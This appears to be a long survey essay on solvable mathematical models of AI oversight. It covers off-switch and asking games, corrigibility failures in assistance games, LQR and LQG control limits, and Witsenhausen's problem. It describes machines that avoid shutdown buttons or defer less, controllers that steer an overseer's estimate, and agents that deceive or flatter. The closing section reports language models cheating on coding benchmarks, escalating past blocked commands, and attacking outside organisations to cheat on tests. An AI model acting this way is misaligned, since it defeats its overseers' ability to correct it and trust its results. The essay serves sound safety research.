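If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The average rises to 1.75 because the user can now infer the type of code from being asked. If the assistant could report the type of code, it could always defer, and the average would be 2.

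Giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also prove that allowing the assistant one extra message can change its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. However, they show that the assistant can always defer without reducing the average payoff if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

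Deferring less gives a higher payoff in all these examples. Garber and colleagues consider this a concern because the game's payoff may not capture everything the person cares about. In that case, the machine maximizes a proxy by avoiding the off switch.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a human who infers nothing from the fact that a robot asks for her approval. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The expected value is +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is failing. The robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket, but the operator knows only that this happens 30% of the time, which makes the expected value +49 given what she knows. If she treats the question as routine, she lets the robot proceed. The robot can predict this, and asking lowers the payoff by 100, so it proceeds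 without asking and the shelf collapses.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop it when it asks. The robot should then ask whenever the probability that she would object to the hazard exceeds the loss from asking divided by the harm avoided, here 100/840 or about 12%. The 30% no longer matters, because she learns of the hazard from being asked. If the interface asked for approval of everything, she could no longer infer a hazard from being asked. Over repeated rounds, she may also learn from accidents, but only if they happen.

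### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) considers a machine that meets the same human overseer many times. At each step, a fixed, trained policy proposes an action. The machine chooses whether to carry it out ("play") or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the machine down only if the machine asks and the human oversees.

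Their main theorem gives conditions under which the human is no worse off when the machine gains by acting on its own instead of asking. It assumes a *Markov potential game*, in which each player's value is a shared quantity, the potential, plus a term that the player's own policy cannot affect. It also assumes that the human's separate term does not fall when the machine switches from asking to acting on its own. If the machine gains from that switch in some state, the potential must have risen, because the switch cannot change the machine's separate term. The human's separate term has not fallen, so the human is no worse off.

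This is less reassuring than it sounds, since the conditions already tie the machine's interests to the human's. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem trivial. Bounds for players whose objectives differ slightly are more informative. If the two players' values never differ by more than δ, the human is sure to benefit from the machine's autonomy only when the machine gains more than 2δ. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, and both discount the future by a factor γ, a switch that benefits the machine can cost the human at most

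4κ/(1 − γ)

The two rewards can differ by up to 2κ at each step, so a policy's discounted return can differ by up to 2κ/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies doubles this bound, so the human could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 4 when γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01. Small disagreements at each step can therefore add up to a large loss over a long task.

Overman and Bayati tested the game in two settings, both with a shared reward that penalized unsafe actions, asking, and overseeing. In a small grid world, the trained policy had never encountered lava and walked through three patches of it. The overseer could recognize lava but not plan a route, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations had fallen from about 15% to zero, and both players were intervening in about 28% of cases.

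The other setting had 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, often with vague instructions. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the machine and the human overseer. On average, the machine asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer's choices followed almost the same pattern. The experiment shows that two learners can coordinate when the reward correctly identifies what is risky. It does not test a real person's attention or a machine that misjudges risk.

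### If the machine starts with the wrong beliefs

Deference based on uncertainty works only if the machine is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how it can fail. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the machine values the −50 outcome at +54.

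A faulty machine prefers the risky action whether that action is worth 2 or 54, so nothing the human says can change its choice. It ignores a request to shut down for the same reason. The resulting 5% chance of losing 50 makes the average payoff negative however the human plays. If the machine is hard-coded to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average payoff of 0.9.

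The theorem about deference does not apply here because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey argues that designers need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong, so the button should depend on one small, verified component and not on the whole prior. But even with hard-coding, a faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. Compensating it for being shut down does not reliably help, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button can be enough to make the machine avoid it.

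Any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, as one reply in the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out, but the size of the component that has to be right still matters. A sign error in a shutdown command is much easier to find than a missing possibility in a prior over everything people might value. In the post, Freedman and Gleave find that small changes to other assumptions, such as attaching a penalty to feedback or letting the game continue for more than one round, also break the result. They suggest treating a machine's willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree, since behaviour that falls short of the ideal may still prevent the worst outcomes.

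Even with correct reward functions, a robot can fail if it starts with a bad belief. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. The person's shape needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person builds as if alone considers a side placement twice as likely under the person's shape. If the robot initially gave the other shape a probability above two-thirds, it will still consider that shape more likely after seeing a side placement. Placing the block on top would confirm its mistaken belief, so no move by the person can prevent the robot from building the wrong shape.

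The person can correct the robot if it assumes that they choose their moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, so when the person puts it on the side, the robot can be sure which shape they want, whatever it believed before. This works only in games where each goal has an action that identifies it. Other researchers have also objected that real people may not be trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the assumption, even when inaccurate, makes the robot more responsive to people.

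A further objection is that as a machine learns what people want, σ shrinks and so does its reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this between Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At μ = 1, halving σ to 0.5 cuts the incentive from 0.08 to 0.004, so a question that lowers the payoff by 0.05 is worth asking before the change but not after it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a robot with other ways to learn about U may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

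If the machine's beliefs are well calibrated, it is harmless for it to stop deferring, because it does so only when it is very likely to be right. If they are poorly calibrated, the machine may become confident in a mistake, and it will then no longer treat the human's objections as evidence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that a machine with well-founded uncertainty has reason to preserve people's ability to correct it, while one that regards its goal as settled has reason to treat correction as interference.

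Some researchers therefore try to obtain deference without relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result requires a machine that is already trying to serve human preferences, which is itself a hard problem, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts updates to that goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority and ranks deference to people and preserving access to the switch above the task. Such a machine defers however confident it is about the task. But someone has to define deference correctly, and an error in that definition would take priority over every objective ranked below deference.

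## What linear-quadratic assumptions rule out

The examples about asking and switching off could not use LQR, because a linear regulator has no way to ask a question or represent uncertainty about its objective. Each assumption that makes LQR solvable also rules out some kind of misbehaviour, and without that assumption there is often no exact solution.

### A cost with a single valley

If the weights on state and effort are positive, the scalar cost J(K) has only one minimum. Any method that keeps lowering the proxy cost in small steps moves toward the gain at that minimum, and a more powerful optimizer only reaches it sooner. In the traffic simulation described at the start, larger networks exploited the proxy in a way that smaller ones did not. The regulator can't reproduce this, because the behaviour that is optimal under its proxy is always a gradual adjustment of the behaviour the designer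 wanted.

The exception is a cost that fails the detectability condition, like the one that left out the pole's lean. With a = 1.2, every gain above zero and up to 0.2 has an infinite cost, so no series of small improvements leads from a stabilizing gain to the lower-cost option of doing nothing. This loophole is isolated, but it is the only one, its location is obvious, and any positive state weight closes it over an infinite horizon.

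### Uncertainty on a fixed schedule

In LQG, the variance of the state estimate after each reading is sσ²/(s + σ²), which depends on neither the reading nor the controller's actions. In the example system it is 0.66. Readings typically differ from the filter's prediction by about 1.7. A reading that differs by 17 would make an engineer suspect a broken sensor, but the filter moves its estimate by 11 and the variance is still 0.66.

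Because the noise is assumed to be Gaussian, a surprising reading cannot make the state estimate less certain. Suppose that the sensor fails 1% of the time, and that the error in a failed reading has a variance of 100 instead of 1. By direct calculation, an unsurprising reading still lowers the variance of the state estimate from 1.95 to 0.66, but a reading 8 away from the prediction raises it to 2.3. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, note that estimation and control can still be designed separately for any known distribution of independent noise with zero mean (the separation principle), but that for most distributions the best state estimate is intractable to compute.

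Actions in LQG also cannot affect how uncertain the controller is about the state, because each action shifts the state by a known amount, which the filter takes into account. When actions do affect the accuracy of later estimates, control theorists say they have a *dual effect*, because they both steer the system and probe it. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse proved in 1974 that in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the best controller can treat its estimate as the truth if its actions have no dual effect. They also argued the converse, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample, as Corva (2026) recounts in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*.

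Corva shows that a small change, letting the sensor's accuracy depend on the state, brings back the dual effect. A controller expects the state to be 0 if it does nothing and 2 if it pushes, with a variance of 2 either way. If the sensor's accuracy is fixed, the next reading is equally informative in both cases. Suppose instead that the variance of the reading error is 1 + x², where x is the state, so the sensor is less accurate away from zero. Evaluated at the expected state, the error variance is 1 if the controller does nothing and 5 if it pushes. The reading then provides 0.55 nats of information if the controller does nothing and 0.17 if it pushes, which gives the controller a reason not to push.

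An even simpler model shows what can go wrong when a controller treats its estimate as the truth. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026), the controller chooses an input u and observes θu plus Gaussian noise, where θ is unknown. Suppose the ideal input is θ, the loss is (u − θ)², and the controller's initial belief about θ has mean 0 and variance 1. A controller that acts on its best guess chooses u = 0 and observes only noise, so it learns nothing and keeps choosing 0, for an expected loss of 10 over ten steps. If it instead starts with u = 1, the expected loss of that step is 2, but the variance of its belief falls to 0.5 and the total expected loss is at most 6.5.

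This failure, in which a machine doesn't learn because it acts on its best guess, cannot happen in LQG with known dynamics. Models in which it can happen are not easy to solve exactly. Wang and colleagues note that even their one-parameter model generally has no closed-form solution over several steps. The model of a machine following a drifting target was solvable because asking was a separate action that reset the machine's error to zero.

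### A policy that cannot tell when it is watched

An agent that behaves well only under observation needs a policy that depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose we give the regulator an extra input w, equal to 1 when the overseer is watching and 0 otherwise. A linear policy then has the form

u = −Kx − kw

A linear policy can use the signal w to add a constant push, but its response to x is the same whether or not it is watched. To balance the pole only when watched, the policy would need a term proportional to wx, which is not linear.

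However, a linear gain can vary with time, which let the agent cancel the pole's lean just before each reading by following a known timetable. A modeller can also include the overseer in the system. If the overseer estimates the state with a Kalman filter, the estimate follows linear dynamics, so the modeller can add it as another state variable. A controller whose cost depends on the estimate will then steer the estimate and may mislead the overseer.

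Linear-quadratic models can represent concealment from a known sensor, but the controller applies the same rule whatever the circumstances. It doesn't estimate how suspicious the overseer is, or behave well until the chance of being caught is low. The models therefore can't represent strategic deception, in which an agent decides whether and when to mislead.

### Two controllers with different information

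An overseer and a machine usually know different things, and this alone can make a linear-quadratic problem intractable. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a problem with only two steps. The initial state is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 25. The first controller sees it exactly and can move it by u₁, at a cost of 0.04u₁². The second controller sees the new state plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 and can move the state at no cost. The total cost is the first controller's cost plus the square of the final state.

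If the second controller also knew the initial state, it could work out the new state exactly and cancel it, as Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, note. The total cost would be zero, and the best rules would be linear. Without that knowledge, the costs are:

| First controller's rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Cancel the whole state | 1.00 |
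| Do nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.960 |
| Move the state to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 0.404 |
| Best rule with two positions | 0.365 |
| Staircase with slightly sloping steps | 0.167 |

A linear rule can only shrink or stretch the state, and the effort of shrinking it enough to help the second controller nearly outweighs the benefit. A rule that moves the state to one of two positions makes it easy to read without making it small. If the state is always +4 or −4, the second controller misreads its sign only about 3 times in 100,000 and can otherwise cancel it completely. The first controller's action therefore moves the state and also conveys information to the second controller. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found the staircase rule by improving the two controllers in turn.

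Linear rules fail for many parameter values. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) found the exact conditions under which a linear rule is best. Their formula implies that with an initial variance of 25, the first controller's effort would have to be penalized about 98 times as heavily for a linear rule to be best. They also prove that whenever linear rules are not optimal, the best first rule is not "tame" in a technical sense, so no formula made of finitely many polynomial pieces can describe it exactly. Simple rules may still come very close to the lowest cost.

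Multiple minima also reappear. Two linear rules achieve the best linear cost of 0.960, one by shrinking the state by about 4% and the other by about 96%. Zhu and Başar add a third controller and find three minima among the linear rules. The lowest minimum changes as the initial variance rises past about 21.9 and again past 28.2, so the best gains jump.

John Doyle, a control theorist, questioned whether Witsenhausen's problem matters in practice. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) describes how linear rules become optimal again if the controllers have a perfect communication channel between them, or if the cost is based on the worst case instead of the average. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) replies that the difficulty remains if the channel is imperfect. It also shows that rules with discrete positions can beat linear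 ones by an arbitrarily large factor when the noise is bounded, or when an adversary chooses a bounded disturbance.

This matters for alignment because people also signal through their actions, as the person in the paperclip example did. That game was small enough to solve, but a larger one may not be solvable even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

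Doyle's best-known result, from 1978, is that LQG control with a single controller has no guaranteed stability margins. These margins measure how far the real system can differ from the model before it becomes unstable. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the controller's pushes can be stronger or weaker than modelled, and the *phase margin* is the amount of lag the system can tolerate. LQR in continuous time does have generous guarantees. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) gives them as any factor above one half and a lag of up to 60 degrees.

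*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works through a discrete-time version of Doyle's example, an unstable system with two states. The optimal LQG controller fails if the control inputs are 0.1% stronger or 2% weaker than modelled, or if there is a phase lag of more than 0.07 degrees. The controller is optimal for the model but depends on details that no real system would match.

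The contrast between LQR and LQG is weaker in discrete time, which most of the examples so far use. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) points out that discrete-time LQR has no uniform margins either, even though its controller observes the state perfectly. For example, in the scalar regulator with a = 10 and b = 1, positive weights always give a gain of at least 9.9, and any gain above 11 is unstable, so pushes 12% stronger than modelled destabilize the system.

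The pole with a = 1.2 does not show Doyle's problem. By direct calculation, its LQR controller works as long as the pushes have between 0.25 and 2.77 times their modelled strength, and its LQG controller works between 0.33 and 4.77 times. A design method that looks safe on a testbed with one state can therefore be unsafe on a system with two.

The problem also arises in practice at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory that uses feedback to control its instruments. According to *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every pure LQG design that beat the existing hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Limiting how strongly the feedback loop can amplify disturbances improved the margins.

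Doyle's result is compatible with the finding that small errors in the gain add very little cost. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves a similar result for LQG controllers based on a slightly wrong model, whose excess cost grows only with the square of the error. But this holds only when the error is below a threshold that depends on the system and can be extremely small. The source of the error also matters. If the model is correct, a controller with positive but wrong weights still stabilizes the scalar regulator, whereas a controller with the right weights and a slightly wrong model may not.

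### When the noise distribution is uncertain

Some assumptions can be relaxed without losing the solution. Taşkesen and colleagues let an adversary choose the noise distributions, each within a given distance of a known zero-mean Gaussian, where distance can be KL divergence or one of several other standard measures. The controller minimizes its expected cost under the worst distributions the adversary can choose.

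The best policy is provably still linear in the observations. The worst noise is again Gaussian with mean zero, but with a larger variance. A constant disturbance would not help the adversary, since the controller could anticipate and cancel it. Solving a series of ordinary LQG problems gives the worst case, and the results extend to tasks that never end.

This gives only narrow protection, because the gain K does not depend on the noise and so only the filter can change. In the example system, doubling the variance of the gusts makes the filter move its estimate 76% of the way to each reading instead of 66%, while K stays at 0.79. Doubling the variance of both the gusts and the reading errors changes neither the filter nor K. The adversary also cannot change the cost or the dynamics, or correlate the noise terms, so the method cannot protect against a wrong objective or the slightly stronger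 pushes in Doyle's example.

### Small problems with distant exploits

Finite decision problems can include the hidden loopholes that LQR lacks, and small ones can still be solved exactly. In the grid world of *Q-Learning Lab*, the goal is eight steps from the start and worth 10, while the nearest pit is four steps away. Each earlier step costs 0.1, and every step of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.95. If falling into the pit is worth R, the two routes are worth

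goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + ... + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

pit: 0.95³R − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

They are equal at the threshold of 7.774 mentioned earlier. A small increase across that threshold switches the best policy from avoiding the pit to heading straight there. In LQR, by contrast, a small change in the weights changes the best gain only slightly.

Learning can also fail in the grid world in a way that it does not for the scalar regulator. At R = 5, the pit route is worth only 4.0, but every training episode ended in a pit. Falling in ended the episode before the agent could reach the goal, so it rarely learned what the goal was worth. A regulator that follows the gradient of its cost may stop too early, but it can't get stuck in a second minimum because the cost has only one.

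Enumerating every state soon becomes impractical. The neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov described a class of *linearly solvable* problems in 2006 that are much easier to compute. Left alone, the system moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x). The controller can change these probabilities, and pays the KL divergence between the new ones and the old ones in addition to a cost q(x) for being in each state. If V(x) is the least total cost from x and z(x) = e^(−V(x)), minimizing over the new probabilities gives

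z(x) = e^(−q(x)) × the sum over x′ of p(x′|x)z(x′)

This equation is linear in z, even though the costs can have any shape. The best controller multiplies each probability p(x′|x) by z(x′) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an exploit requires six unusual moves in a row, each with a 10% chance if the controller does nothing, and any other move leads to the intended outcome. The exploit then has a one-in-a-million chance. If the proxy gives it an extra reward of R and no other costs apply, the best controller reaches it with these probabilities, by direct calculation:

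| Extra reward R | Chance of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The exploit becomes dominant once R exceeds about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. This model can therefore represent a rare strategy that becomes dominant as its reward grows, which LQR cannot. But the controller can only make possible moves more or less likely, so it can never reach an exploit that has zero probability without control. It is also given the dynamics from the start, so it has nothing to discover by experiment.

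### Agents with the wrong model of the world

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study agents whose model of the world cannot fit the truth. In their model of sycophancy, an agent either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1. It believes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, and it chooses the value of θ that best fits its experience. If it agrees in a fraction π of cases, that value is

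θ = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

Suppose p_S = 0.7 and p_H = 0.9, so correction is the better choice. An agent that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.7, concludes that correction would win approval only 30% of the time, and continues to agree. An agent that always corrects arrives at θ = 0.1 and continues to correct. If both probabilities are below one half, each behaviour looks worse than the alternative once the agent has tried it for long enough, so the agent keeps switching. For honesty to be the only lasting outcome, p_H must be above one half and p_S below it.

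A wrong model leads to behaviour whose results seem to confirm the model. This mechanism is sound, and LQG with known dynamics cannot represent it. But the boundary at one half comes from the agent's assumption that the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent assumed they added up to 1.4, the boundary would be at 0.7. The paper's account of hallucination uses the same model with the actions renamed.

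Xu and colleagues model deception with a payoff of 10 for an honest action, 100 for a successful deception and −100 for a detected one. Deception is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of detection is below 0.45. An agent whose prior rules out any chance above 0.1 will therefore deceive however often it is caught. They conclude that an agent's prior beliefs, not the size of rewards, determine whether it is safe. Their formula contradicts this. If the payoff for detected deception were −1,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.08, and the same agent would choose honesty once it had been caught often enough to believe the chance was 0.1.

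The experiments tested the theory on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model made 50 consecutive choices and could see its last 10 results. In the deception game, system prompts limited what the models were supposed to believe. Models prompted to be overconfident deceived nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain, and models prompted to be pessimistic almost never did, even when detection was impossible. These results show that prompts can override evidence in the conversation, but not that training gives models such fixed beliefs, because the experimenters supplied the beliefs and never changed the models' weights.

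The sycophancy experiment is also weaker evidence than the paper suggests. As predicted, the models switched most often when both actions were rarely rewarded. But a rule that repeats an action if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't would do the same without any model of the world. If each action were rewarded 20% of the time, that rule would switch on 80% of steps.

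## How well the results carry over to neural networks and language models

A result about a regulator could carry over to a large network in several senses. In the weakest sense, the network can fail in the same way. In a stronger sense, a change such as more optimization affects both systems in the same direction. In the strongest sense, a formula derived for the regulator predicts a number measured on the network.

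### The linearization principle

In the blog post *The Linearization Principle*, Recht gives a general argument for studying linear problems first. He writes that an algorithm that does "crazy things when restricted to linear models" will also do them on complex nonlinear ones. He considers doing well on linear models necessary but not sufficient, and compares it to solving 2SAT, an easy special case of the hard logic puzzle 3SAT. Solving 2SAT doesn't show that someone can solve 3SAT, but a supposed 3SAT solver that takes exponential time on 2SAT is suspect.

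Recht's example is Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. He and his collaborators found that networks trained with Adam consistently had higher test error than networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but they could learn little from the benchmarks about why. They then studied linear models with more parameters than data points, where they could work out exactly which solution each algorithm reaches, and constructed data on which gradient descent generalizes perfectly and Adam does no better than guessing. Variants of Adam nevertheless became standard for training large language models, so a method that fails on some linear problems can still be useful.

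The principle is about methods that are supposed to work widely, including safeguards against misalignment. For example, accepting any proxy that correlates strongly with the true cost is not a reliable safeguard. In the regulator, a proxy whose best policy lets the pole fall still has a correlation of exactly 1 with the true cost under a fixed gain.

However, the principle applies only to methods, so it doesn't cover failures. A regulator lets the pole fall when its cost function omits the pole's lean, but a network with an incomplete reward won't necessarily fail in a similar way. A network may also have hidden exploits even though the regulator has none.

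### Simple baselines in reinforcement learning

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest method that could solve a standard set of benchmarks in which simulated bodies learn to move. Their controllers multiply the state by a matrix, as in LQR, although the bodies' dynamics are far from linear. The method tries random changes to the matrix, each paired with its opposite, and moves the matrix towards the changes that earned more reward. It needed about as much data as the best neural network methods and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them.

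Because the method took so little computation, Mania and colleagues could repeat each experiment with 100 random seeds, when most studies used fewer than ten. The method succeeded in about 70% of runs on most tasks but only 20% on one of the walking tasks. Some of the simulated humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Researchers using only three seeds could easily have missed this variation.

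Mania and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers measured success. The humanoid earned 5 points for every step on which it had not fallen over, so it could collect almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. One earlier paper had used a success threshold of 2,500. When Mania and colleagues trained with this bonus, their method found policies that stood still. Their best humanoid earned 11,600 under the same reward by moving, so the learner had failed to find the best policy, as with the pit worth +5 in *Q-Learning Lab*, even though the result looks like reward hacking. The scalar regulator could not have shown this problem, because its cost has only one minimum.

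Mania and colleagues proposed LQR with unknown dynamics as an additional benchmark because its best achievable cost is known. Without control, the state of their three-variable test system grows by up to 2.4% per step and takes about 29 steps to double, so the instability is hard to detect in a short trial. Estimating A and B and then solving the Riccati equation required orders of magnitude less data than random search.

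Their results also include an exception to the linearization principle. One version of their method rescales each state variable by its typical size. The method could not learn the humanoid task, the hardest of the walking tasks, without this rescaling. But rescaling is impractical for LQR, because the states grow exponentially whenever the policy fails to stabilize the system. Requiring every method to pass the LQR test would therefore have ruled out the version that solved the humanoid task.

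### Errors that compound

Research on imitation provides a clearer case of a linear result that carried over to networks. Suppose an expert holds the state constant, so that a − bK = 1, and a small error in an imitator's gain changes this factor by 0.01. If the state is 1 and b = 1, the imitator's action differs from the expert's by only 0.01. But after 1,000 steps under the imitator's control, the state grows to about 21,000 if the factor is 1.01, or shrinks to 0.00004 if it is 0.99. The same error would hardly matter in the earlier example system, where the optimal factor is 0.41.

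Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, proved a result of this kind for a linear system. They then trained neural networks to copy an expert that makes a simulated body walk. To make the task as easy as they could, they used 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, with no randomness in the expert or the simulator. The networks' error on the expert's data fell smoothly during training, but their reward when controlling the body fluctuated widely, sometimes from one update to the next.

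Block and colleagues tried 278 variations. The swings persisted when they changed the network's design, added standard regularization, or used unlimited fresh data. Smaller learning rates and larger batches helped, and averaging the network's weights over many updates helped most.

They use a second solvable model to explain why averaging helps. In this model, a single parameter has a quadratic training loss, but the reward collapses if the parameter moves too far from its best value. Suppose the limit on that distance is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient noise has variance 1. By direct calculation, the parameter is beyond the limit about 66% of the time. A running average of the parameter that gives each new value a weight of 0.001 is beyond it less than once in 100,000 updates.

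The model correctly predicts that averaging helps, but it also implies that shrinking the learning rate fast enough would work as well. Block and colleagues note that such theory cannot explain why large learning rates benefit deep networks. The swings were milder for the humanoid, and a colleague who checked a simulated quadcopter found them harmless there.

Block and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in language models with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Two versions of a model, one update apart, continued the same story differently. In one continuation, a boy and his dog agree to share a ball, and in the other, a frog jumps out of a pit with the ball. Small differences can therefore grow as a model generates text. The experiment measured how much the stories diverged, not how good they were, so it does not show that the text gets worse.

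Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The core of their proof uses two linear systems with two state variables each. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well destabilizes one of them.

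More complicated policies can avoid this failure. In simulations of a system built to be difficult, plain imitation did badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Roboticists already used both techniques, mainly to copy experts who solve a task in several ways. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the techniques can help even when the expert solves it in only one way. This is another limit on the linearization principle, because restricting the learner to simple policies causes the failure.

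The exponential growth also does not carry over to text. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that errors compound at most polynomially when actions are discrete, as words are. A network can choose exactly the same word as the expert with high probability, but it can't match a real-valued action exactly. Suppose that on the expert's own text, the network picks a different word with probability ε at each step, and that the cost per step is at most 1. The chance that it has picked a different word within H steps is at most εH, so the total extra cost is at most εH², which grows quadratically with H rather than exponentially. If ε is one in a million and H is 1,000, the extra cost is at most 1.

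### Sudden drops in true reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the source of the traffic example, tested nine proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine, and in four of these cases the behaviour changed suddenly. The results depended on what was wrong with the proxy:

| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Sudden change |
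|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different quantity used for the same goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only part of the system measured | 1 | 1 | 1 |

LQR is best suited to representing wrong weights, and its formulas suggest that moderate errors in the weights do little harm. Three of the four cases fit that prediction, although four proxies chosen by the experimenters are weak evidence. In one, the Atari proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, and longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Gradient descent produced the same rise and fall in the regulator whose proxy put too little weight on effort. The fourth case does not fit, because when the proxy put too little weight on the cost of changing lanes, larger networks suddenly switched to different behaviour, which a quadratic cost with positive weights cannot produce.

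The insulin proxy included the risk to the patient's health but not the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the true reward fell gradually. A regulator with no penalty on control effort errs in the same way. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* puts a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit at $1,350, so 100 extra units are worth buying only if they lower the chance of a visit by at least 2.4 percentage points. An LQR analysis could have predicted the direction of this error but not how it would depend on network size, because the regulator has no equivalent of network size.

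The traffic example needs a different model. Suppose n cars on the highway drive at 30 metres per second if nobody merges and at 28 if one car does. Letting the car in gives an average speed of 28. Stopping it gives an average of 30n/(n + 1), which is higher once n exceeds 14. But the stopped car never arrives, so the average travel time becomes infinite. This two-option decision problem is enough to predict the exploit, but not how large a network must be to find it.

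A model cannot include an exploit that its author doesn't know about. In the Atari game, some agents discovered a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued, which earned them a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting. Someone writing a solvable model from the game's rules would have left out the bug.

### Reward hacking in recent language models

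*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different benchmark. According to the audit, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts.

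The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts such behaviour into four levels, according to what the model exploits. Each has a rough counterpart among the solvable models discussed so far:

| What the model exploits | Example | Nearest solvable model |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Longer or more flattering answers | A proxy that points in a slightly wrong direction |
| Outcomes that look alike to the evaluator | A correct answer with invented reasoning | A second pole that the overseer cannot see |
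| The judge | Errors hidden from a grading model | A controller that steers the overseer's estimate |
| The test environment | Rewritten tests | A small decision problem that includes this option |

The counterparts become less informative further down the table. A wrong direction in the proxy can have consequences its author did not foresee. But a decision problem in which the agent can rewrite the tests can only show when doing so becomes attractive, and its author must already have thought of that option to include it.

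Solvable models can still help explain what happens when developers close a loophole. Rogero reports that language models often escalate. When Qwen's developers blocked some commands that agents had used to find answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried others. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face and several other organizations, apparently to cheat on their tests.

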